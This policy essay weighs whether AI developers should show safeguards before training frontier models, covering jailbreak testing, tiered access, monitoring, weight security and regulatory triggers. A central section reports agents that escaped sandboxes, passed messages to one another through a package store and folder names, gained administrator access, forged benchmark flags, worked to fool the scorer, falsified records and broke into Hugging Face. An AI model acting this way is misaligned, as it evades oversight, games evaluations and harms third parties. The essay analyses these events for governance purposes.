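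The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, and Astra may be harder to break than those. OpenAI gave four private testing firms more information than a customer would have, including which layer of safeguards had blocked an attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some that produced help with attacking software, and the company then added defences against them. It still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

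### Identity checks and tiered access

With tiered access, a developer gives customers different abilities depending on what it knows about them, because a request that is dangerous from a stranger may be routine from a security company. Campus Technology reported that the publicly available version of Astra reviews code for security flaws and writes repairs, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's full hacking abilities for its small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders some of those abilities through a programme called Daybreak.

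Completion rates differ greatly between tiers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such proof programs under its standard safeguards and 92% in the Daybreak Blue tier. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission against themselves, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even in Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests. A higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specially for security work. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of such requests.

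Because a user's access tier determines which abilities they can use, security rests largely on the checks that decide who gets into the higher tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. From September 2026, individual members also had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account harder to hijack. These checks can keep a criminal with an ordinary account away from the most dangerous abilities, but they are weaker against a dishonest employee of an approved company or an attacker who takes over that company's systems.

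Much of the burden of these safeguards falls on legitimate users. Before Astra's release, OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. OpenAI also has a financial interest in approving customers because it regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

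### Monitoring of accounts

A filter that examines one exchange at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges. When an account reaches a set risk level, OpenAI may review it further, first with automated tools and sometimes with human reviewers. It can then apply stricter refusals, withdraw some abilities, or suspend or ban the user. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

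Monitoring can catch jailbreaks that got past the filters, and it may expose distillation if an account sends a suspicious number of questions. But it often detects misuse only after the model has given some help, and a banned user can try to return under another name. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. A security researcher's work can look much like a criminal's, which is why OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". The success of monitoring is hard to measure because a company can't count the malicious accounts it missed.

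### Protecting the weights

A developer can protect model weights from theft by encrypting them, limiting which employees and programs can access them, and restricting what data can leave its network. OpenAI describes all of these measures, along with systems to detect attempts to remove weights and a programme to identify insider threats. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Such measures can slow research because they restrict access that engineers need.

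There is much less evidence on how well security controls work than there is for classifiers. OpenAI lists its controls but gives no figure for how long they would hold off a skilled intruder. The escape of its agents in July 2026 showed that isolation the company had relied on could fail, although it did not involve theft of the weights.

### What a company can show before pretraining

Of these safeguards, the imaginary company could have only data filtering and protection of the weights fully in place in January, before pretraining starts.

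| Safeguard | What can exist before pretraining | What needs the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The filter, the filtered text, and tests on small models | A test of whether the full-sized model lacks the knowledge |
| Refusals | Training examples and methods | The refusals themselves, and any test of them |
| Classifiers | Programs that screen text, with results from older models | Classifiers that use the model's activations, and attacks on the whole system |
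| Tiered access | Identity checks and rules for customers | A decision about which abilities to restrict |
| Account monitoring | A system in use for older models | Signs of misuse that depend on new abilities |
| Protection of the weights | Encryption, access limits, and attempted break-ins by testers | Continued protection of each saved copy |

The company might argue that if classifiers worked for its last model, they will work for the next. Cunningham and colleagues lend this some support by treating the classifier as the main influence on resistance to attack, even when the underlying model changes. But the UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if the defences around it don't improve as well.

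Recent progress has also made the timing problem worse. Classifiers based on activations helped make Anthropic's system accurate while using little compute, but OpenAI has to train its own separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A company therefore can't build these classifiers until the model exists.

A developer that skips data filtering before pretraining can't add it later without repeating pretraining, and methods for suppressing knowledge afterwards are much easier to undo. Requiring safeguards before pretraining could therefore limit biological misuse in a way that a later test could not. Filtering probably helps less against hacking, so there the main benefit of the same requirement would be securing the model's weights.

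### Three meanings of "strong"

No company could show safeguards that nobody can get past, so a workable rule needs a lower standard of "strong".

One option is to require a list of measures, such as filtered data, encrypted weights, classifiers and identity checks. An inspector can check whether a company has them, and the company can put some in place before pretraining. But a company can have every measure on the list and still not be well protected. The models that held out for 10 minutes and for 7 hours both had safeguards. Lists also become outdated. A rule written in early 2025 might have required separate classifiers for requests and answers, a design that Anthropic found inadequate a year later.

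A regulator could instead require a measured resistance to attack, for example that experts find no universal jailbreak in 100 hours. This would leave the company free to choose its methods. The regulator would still have to decide who attacks, on which subjects, and with what tools and inside information. Cunningham and colleagues' experience with outside experts shows how much those choices matter. The result would also become less reliable as attackers' tools improved. A model can also score well by refusing almost everything, which OpenAI suspects explains some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra. Any such test would therefore need to limit false refusals. Most importantly, the test needs a trained model, so it suits a condition on release much better than one on pretraining.

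"Strong" can also mean that someone has judged the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI used this standard when it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its leadership made the decision using a report and advice from an internal safety group. The company published only a summary of the report because the details could help attackers. Whoever makes such a judgement can weigh the safeguards against what the model can do and what attackers could do without it, ideally in a safety case. The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who should decide for the people who would bear it. A judgement made before pretraining would also have to rest on a forecast of the model's abilities, because safeguards that are ample for a model with mediocre hacking skills may be inadequate for one with excellent skills.

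## Why act at training rather than at release

A developer can show so little before pretraining that it might seem more sensible to let it train the model and test the result before release. Supporters of a condition on training reply that some of the harm could already have happened by then. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can steal or misuse a trained model before its developer releases it.
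2. Nobody can recall a copy that has left the developer's control.
3. Nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.
4. The developer doesn't bear most of the harm its model could cause, so it will accept more risk than the public would.
5. A rule that applies only at release therefore comes too late to prevent some harms.

The conclusion follows from the first premise alone. The others explain why early harms could be serious and why a company might not prevent them unless required to. The conclusion is also too modest to show that training limits are necessary. A duty to guard the weights, or restrictions on how staff use an unreleased model, might prevent the same harms without requiring a company to prove anything about jailbreaks before it trains.

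### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence that harm can come before release is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. They installed software from Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's network.

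The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note there for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used the shared information to get online.

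On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, Artifactory failed under the load, and staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The staff took Artifactory offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

A day later, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible because the specified flaw gave them no access. They organised projects to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments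 to others.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to forge the flags. They didn't rely on the forgeries because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get around this check. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented it, so the forged flags would have passed.

The agents used Hugging Face login credentials they had found on the public internet and flaws in the company's software. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the worker programs that process its datasets, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions and found that the only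 customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of this, so a rule about release would not have applied to it.

No malicious user was involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, however. Hugging Face reported it to the police before knowing who was responsible, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for controls before release, such as isolation and monitoring, than for safeguards against misuse. The two overlap a little, since OpenAI says the guardrails around its public products, which it had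 left off for the tests, would have detected the attack as unsafe.

A single check before training also probably would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI believed its sandboxes were isolated, and an inspector reviewing the design in the spring might well have agreed. The better opportunities came later, when staff saw agents getting online in May and when the alarm went off in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

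### What remains disputed

Accounts of the motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Both may be partly right, since different agents had different tasks, but METR's account is more worrying. A company can stop agents from stealing answers by hiding them better, but agents that tamper with the scoring are interfering with how people supervise them. These agents also researched how to falsify their own records, and METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

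OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue but now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It is still unclear why the models did so. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough investigation would require outsiders to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

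METR's investigation was much narrower. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and left out the incidents in May. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

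The number of similar incidents is also in dispute. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and the cases in the larger figure were not necessarily successful attacks.

People close to the incident have drawn opposite lessons from it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one we get. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reported that Delangue, whose company was the victim, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero and recommends open models as part of the answer to the industry's risks. One break-in can't settle that disagreement, but it does establish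 that an unreleased model can damage a company that never agreed to take part in the test.

### Theft, forecasts and unpaid harm

The incident involved no theft of weights, so the claim that someone could steal a model before release needs other support. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes licensing, provides some in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He points out that anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, and he expects people to use blackmail and bribery to get them. This supports the claim that theft is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights doesn't help much in estimating the odds for a closed model, because Meta had sent those weights to outside researchers.

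Nobody can recall a stolen model, but its value to a thief declines over time, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. If models with the same skills as a stolen one become cheap to train within a few years, the theft brings the danger forward by that much. That could still be very harmful if defenders needed the time, and some of what a thief does with the model, such as starting an epidemic, would be irreversible even if the model soon became ordinary.

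OpenAI's own figures are good evidence for the premise about unknown abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a history of OpenAI's progress in pretraining, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

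Perplexity improves fairly predictably with more computing and data, but it is not obvious what practical skills a given level will bring. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who responded to a graph of the measure that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Zvi also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came after pretraining, so a forecast of GPT-5.2's abilities from its pretraining alone would have been badly wrong.

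Still, "until it exists" is too strong, because a model exists in some form from the first day of training and a developer can test saved copies along the way. The uncertainty is therefore a better argument for testing during a training run than for deciding everything before it starts.

The premise about who bears the harm is an application of a familiar idea in economics, that people take too many risks when others pay for the accidents. Suppose better safeguards would delay a run at a cost to the company of $100 million, and would reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. On average the delay prevents $500 million of harm, so it is worth having. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, the delay saves it just $50 million, and it will go ahead. In general, a company that looks only at its own accounts will wait if

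*s* × *d* × *H* > *C*

where *H* is the harm, *d* is the reduction in its probability, *s* is the share the company would pay and *C* is the cost of waiting. The share tends to fall as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. The incentive is therefore weakest for the disasters that most concern supporters of the rule.

The California case suggests how small the share might be for lesser harms. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing credits METR's investigators used to study a single incident. But a court might count many more violations, and the state is also seeking an injunction that could cost OpenAI far more.

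OpenAI tightened its security without a court order, and Help Net Security reported that this had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. The company clearly has its own reasons to avoid another break-in. But it took on most of these costs after the damage to Hugging Face, and a more cautious company also has to worry that its rivals won't wait.

### Regulate use, not development

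Howard's main objection is that a trained model is only a mathematical function, which turns numbers into other numbers and does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act. He concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He thinks governments should regulate risky applications and punish people who do harm. They already treat computers and pens this way, and don't require the makers to guarantee that nobody will misuse them.

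This description of training was more natural in 2023. Reinforcement learning now gives agents tools and lets them act, and the agents that got online in May 2026 did so during training runs. Howard could answer that giving an agent tools counts as use, even inside the developer's own laboratory. He already favours disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure and, in some cases, safety checks beforehand. But if the same rule covered agents in training, a company would have to secure the agents' environment before starting a reinforcement learning run, which is in effect a condition on training. His distinction would then mainly protect pretraining, where the model only predicts text and the remaining danger is theft.

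Liability for use also works better in some cases than in others. It suits the July incident quite well, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and the victim could identify the company. But it would do little to deter a state hacking group with a stolen model, or a terrorist who doesn't expect to survive.

Howard would also protect the things that attackers need or target. If a desktop DNA printer could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers. He thinks this would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers. Unlike any limit on closed models, it would also protect against models that anyone can download. Software is harder to protect because attackers can exploit flaws that the owner doesn't know about. A government could both secure DNA printers and regulate training.

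Howard's deeper worry is that if only a few companies have full use of the best models and everyone else gets a restricted service, those companies could become more powerful than any state. This is a stronger objection to limits on release than to limits on training. Under a strict release rule, a company could train a very capable model, fail the public tests and go on using it privately. A limit on training would restrict the company as well as its customers, although a licence that only established companies could obtain would recreate the concentration of power that Howard fears.

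Kapoor and Narayanan object that a licence to train would be nearly impossible to enforce. Malicious developers would ignore it, and finding them would require more and more surveillance as training became cheaper. They allow that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but think it would help for a few years at most. Their argument is strongest against trying to stop everyone from building dangerous models. A rule for a handful of known companies can reduce misuse of those companies' own models even if regulators never find secret laboratories. But its benefits in the few years before others catch up must justify the burden it imposes, and that depends on whether defenders use the time to prepare.

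### Testing, forecasting and defensive research

A practical objection is that developers need a trained model to test safeguards. OpenAI says it runs evaluations such as ExploitGym partly to work out which safeguards a model will need. This objection applies to demanding proof before pretraining that a model refuses malicious requests, but not to requiring secure weights and filtered data by then.

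Developers can get some of the missing evidence from smaller models. While OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold in August 2026, it trained models at a smaller scale to study their behaviour and check its safeguards. However, a larger run may produce an ability that the smaller ones lacked, and the safeguards will not have been tested against it.

This leads to the objection that any condition would be arbitrary. If nobody can say which training run will produce a model capable of dangerous hacking, a regulator has no good reason to draw the line in one place rather than another. Pachocki's proposal for common limits illustrates the difficulty. *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, in The Business Times, noted that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

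A regulator can avoid some of the guesswork by basing the duties on test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already does this within one company. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Applying the levels still takes judgement, but nobody has to predict the result of a training run. Security has to be in place before the first test, so there the regulator would have to assume that the model might turn out to be dangerous. Some of that effort will be wasted on models that turn out to be harmless, as is normal for a precaution.

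Finally, defenders need capable models too. OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, including defending against other models. METR's investigators could not have read their transcripts in the time available without AI help. A ban on training would deny defenders these tools, while requiring safeguards first would delay them. How much the delay would hurt depends on how much defenders can still do with existing models. They can probably still do a great deal to find and repair software flaws. Existing models may be less useful for research on controlling a new kind of model, because they may not behave in the way that researchers need to study. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, and a regulator could do the same by letting such work resume first.

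### Securing the weights first and checking during the run

One compromise would require a company to secure its weights before training but let it leave tests for misuse until afterwards. This deals directly with theft, and the company can comply before it has a model. But it allows a model to become extremely capable before anyone outside the company has to consider what it can do. Securing the weights alone also would not have stopped the July break-in. The rule would have to cover the places where agents train and take tests, and require the company to contain the agents as well as keep out thieves.

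The other main compromise is to check the model at intervals during training. A company would test saved copies at agreed points and could train past a given level of ability only after showing that it had matching safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, endorses this in principle, saying that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each successive threshold. Its first condition would concern how well people can monitor the models, so it is aimed more at unauthorised action by the models than at misuse by people.

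OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which a developer can measure safely throughout pretraining because the model doesn't need any tools. But perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Zvi points out that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Developers would also have to test practical skills, especially during RL. Even those tests can understate the danger if the company runs them too early, because a base model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may look less able than it will a month later.

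Checks also take time. If the company halts the run for each one, expensive chips sit idle. If it tests a saved copy while training continues, the model may pass the threshold before the results arrive.

Security has to come first of the two compromises, because the checks depend on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the kind of test that a staged rule would require, and more frequent tests in insecure sandboxes would have created more opportunities for a break-in. The imaginary company could sensibly combine the two by securing the weights and test environments and filtering the data by January, testing for dangerous abilities during pretraining and again before and during RL, and having outsiders attack the refusals and classifiers once those exist. Some of those attacks would have to happen before staff start using the model in August.

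Periodic checks could not replace continuous monitoring. The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a monthly test would probably have missed it. California alleges that when another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September, the company detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours. Someone also needs the authority and the duty to stop a run when a warning comes. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced the alarm to the right agents but let them continue.

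## Which models would be covered, and how a regulator would know

A condition on training needs a trigger, a measurable fact that determines which companies and training runs the condition covers. Ideally, the trigger would be how dangerous the finished model is, but the imaginary company can't measure that in January, when it starts pretraining. Lawmakers, developers and researchers have suggested four substitutes.

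| Trigger | Known before pretraining | Main gap | An easy way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The planned total | Skill that comes from better methods, or from more computing at the time of use | Stay just below the threshold and copy skills from a larger model |
| Company revenue or research spending | Last year's accounts | New companies with plenty of money but no history | Move the work to an affiliate |
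| Measured capability | Results from earlier models | Abilities nobody tests for | Test early, or with poor tools |
| Perplexity | A forecast | Progress after pretraining | Put more of the effort into RL |

### Training compute

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A standard formula estimates the total for pretraining:

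compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more. Many models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only the "active" parameters, those that a given token uses.

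A model with 49 billion active parameters therefore needs about 294 billion FLOP per training token. Its training reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens and 10<sup>26</sup> after about 340 trillion. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses the lower figure as a threshold and that a US executive order used the higher one until it was revoked.

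The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can prompt an audit before training begins, because the company chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use compute as a proxy because they often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, the computing needed for a given capability falls to a tenth after ln 10 / ln *g* years. That takes about 2.1 years at a threefold annual improvement and about 1.3 years at a sixfold one. A model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when legislators chose that threshold would need only 10<sup>25</sup> a year or two later, and its developer would no longer need permission to train it. Those rates are assumptions,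 and progress can be slower. The fall in the cost of training image classifiers that Kapoor and Narayanan cite is equivalent to an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall takes 4.3 years.

Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to train models that cross the threshold but are no longer remarkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call this perhaps the most common criticism of the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. The bill's sponsors later added a second test, that training had cost at least $100 million. A fixed threshold can both cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

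A regulator that tracked only the computing power used to train models would have missed a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal research for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

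### RL, distillation and computing at the time of use

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major frontier AI law, in force or in draft, assumed that new abilities came mainly from bigger pretraining runs. It cited reports that companies were struggling to make further progress that way. According to Zvi, OpenAI's pretraining has since improved sharply again, so those reports now look dated. The legal problem remains, because reinforcement learning has also become a major source of progress and the usual formula leaves it out.

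The count can include RL. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6 more, for a total of roughly 8. Suppose the imaginary company pretrains its 49-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens by April, which takes 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. From May to July it trains the model on 5 trillion tokens of its own attempts, which adds about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The company crosses 10<sup>25</sup> in late June, just over halfway through RL.

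A regulator could avoid this by applying the threshold to the total the company plans in January. The company might then plan a short RL run and extend it later, so the rule would have to treat an extension as a new run. It would also have to specify whether discarded attempts count, since generating them still uses computing. A model's skill also doesn't rise in proportion to the total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the extra training that teaches a model to benefit from longer reasoning can improve its performance significantly with very little computing.

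Distillation, in which a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, is harder to count. The formula includes the small model's training compute but not the large one's. A regulator could add the large model's compute to the total, but then a modest chatbot trained on a few thousand of the large model's answers would count as a frontier model. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists other ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch.

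A developer can also train a smaller model and use more computing when it runs, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari suggests that this might reduce the training needed for a given capability from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>24</sup>, though these figures are illustrative. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, observes that many current techniques reach a plateau that no amount of extra computing gets past. That limits the problem, but perhaps not for hacking, where the comparison of seven models on AISI's cyber ranges found no plateau within the budgets tested.

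Ord suggests keeping the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup>, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy computation when they are used. The model with 49 billion active parameters would reach the lower threshold after training on 3.4 trillion tokens. Developers now commonly train their models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would cover far more models than the few at the frontier.

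Directly counting the computing done when a model is used would be even harder. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that several parties can each do part of the work, and that one run's results can feed into another, so it isn't clear where a run begins or ends. A rule about training also faces the simpler problem that, while a model is being trained, nobody knows how much computing the company's customers will buy months later.

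### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these calculations by regulating the company instead of the model. Their trigger might be annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing. A regulator can check last year's spending in the company's accounts before a training run starts, and the company can't avoid regulation by distilling a model or shifting its effort to reinforcement learning. They expect such a trigger to cover only a handful of businesses, since they count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

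Covering companies rather than individual models suits company-wide safeguards. A thief can use the same weakness in a company's network to steal the weights of different models, and a dishonest employee may have access to several. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company can also create risks that don't come from any particular model, for example by mishandling its secret training methods.

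However, a company's spending is a poor guide to the danger of a particular training run. A giant company might need permission to train a small translation model, while a new company with $2 billion from investors could start its first frontier run before it had reported any spending. An established company could avoid the rule by putting the work in a separate subsidiary. To cover the last two cases, the law could count planned as well as past spending and combine the spending of firms under common control.

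Anthropic has proposed combining the triggers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The second condition would exempt universities and small firms if computing becomes cheap. It would also exempt the new company with $2 billion until it had spent half the money. Anthropic wants the criteria to be reviewed at least once a year and eventually to be based on capability instead of computing, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing over time.

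### Measured capability

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the rule is meant to control. A model that could hack into a bank's computers, for example, would be covered whatever its size, and a model without dangerous abilities would be exempt even if it were huge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already uses capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

Before pretraining, though, the company has results only from earlier models. If the last one was close to a dangerous level, a regulator could reasonably require precautions because the next will probably reach it. But the company might dispute that forecast, and neither side could settle the matter until training was under way. Capability is therefore a much better basis for deciding whether a run may continue than whether it may start.

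Tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to emerge as models improve, but doesn't know which ones and accepts that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test less informative.

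A company that wanted a low score could give the model few attempts, little computing power and poor software tools. An honest company could also get a low score, since thorough testing is expensive. The rule would have to specify a minimum effort and who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for a regulatory system because its threshold definitions, measurement methods and assessment institutions were far less developed than other parts of the plan.

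### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on text kept out of training, and lower scores are better. Free Press Journal reported that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

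If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a score of 0.91 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 40% on average (strictly, the geometric average). At 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began solving long-standing mathematical problems, the probability is about 47%, and at 0.69 it is about 50%.

A company can't measure a new model's perplexity before pretraining, but it can forecast it from smaller runs and then track it daily during training. Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as more compute, so a limit based on it shouldn't become outdated the way a compute threshold does. Zvi quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

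Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare across laboratories, which use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code. He believes developers could find ways to compare their models if they agreed to be open, according to a quote in Mint's *Explained*. He also cautions that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, that it misses gains from outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. As models approach that lowest score, smaller improvements will represent larger leaps in ability, so a regulator couldn't simply space its thresholds evenly.

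Differences in how companies divide text into tokens distort the comparison further. Suppose one company's software splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.8 per token, while another's splits the file into 800 longer tokens and its model scores 1.0. Both totals are 800, so the models predicted the file equally well, but the second looks worse per token. Dividing the totals by the number of bytes gives both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested such a measure, called bits per byte, in a statement that Zvi reproduces.

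Microsoft also showed that different companies' models can be compared directly. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked because Microsoft had access to the data and used the same tokens as OpenAI. Rivals without such access would need a neutral body to hold a secret test set, since a company that had seen the text could train on it and get a misleadingly good score.

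Perplexity measures general ability rather than danger, which is a more serious problem for a rule about malicious use. Removing documents about viruses from the training data could make a model much safer without changing its score on computer code. A company could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone that would let developers pass the first limit, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

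The most workable arrangement would probably use several triggers at different times. A regulator could use company size to determine who must secure weights and report runs, the amount of computing planned to identify the runs that need a closer look in January, and capability tests to decide which safeguards the company needs before it continues. Perplexity could help the regulator choose when to run the tests.

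### Finding a hidden or under-reported run

All of these triggers depend on companies reporting honestly. A company could tell the regulator how many active parameters and training tokens it plans to use, which chips it will run and for how long, and the regulator could check the arithmetic in minutes. It would be harder to verify the figures themselves, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cautions that companies don't necessarily track exactly how much computing they use. The law would have to require them to keep records.

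Cloud companies could provide a second set of records. Ansari describes proposals for them to verify who their customers are, as banks do, and to keep logs that a regulator can check. This should work fairly well for pretraining, where one identifiable customer books many chips for months. It helps less when a developer owns its data centres, because both sets of records then come from the company under investigation.

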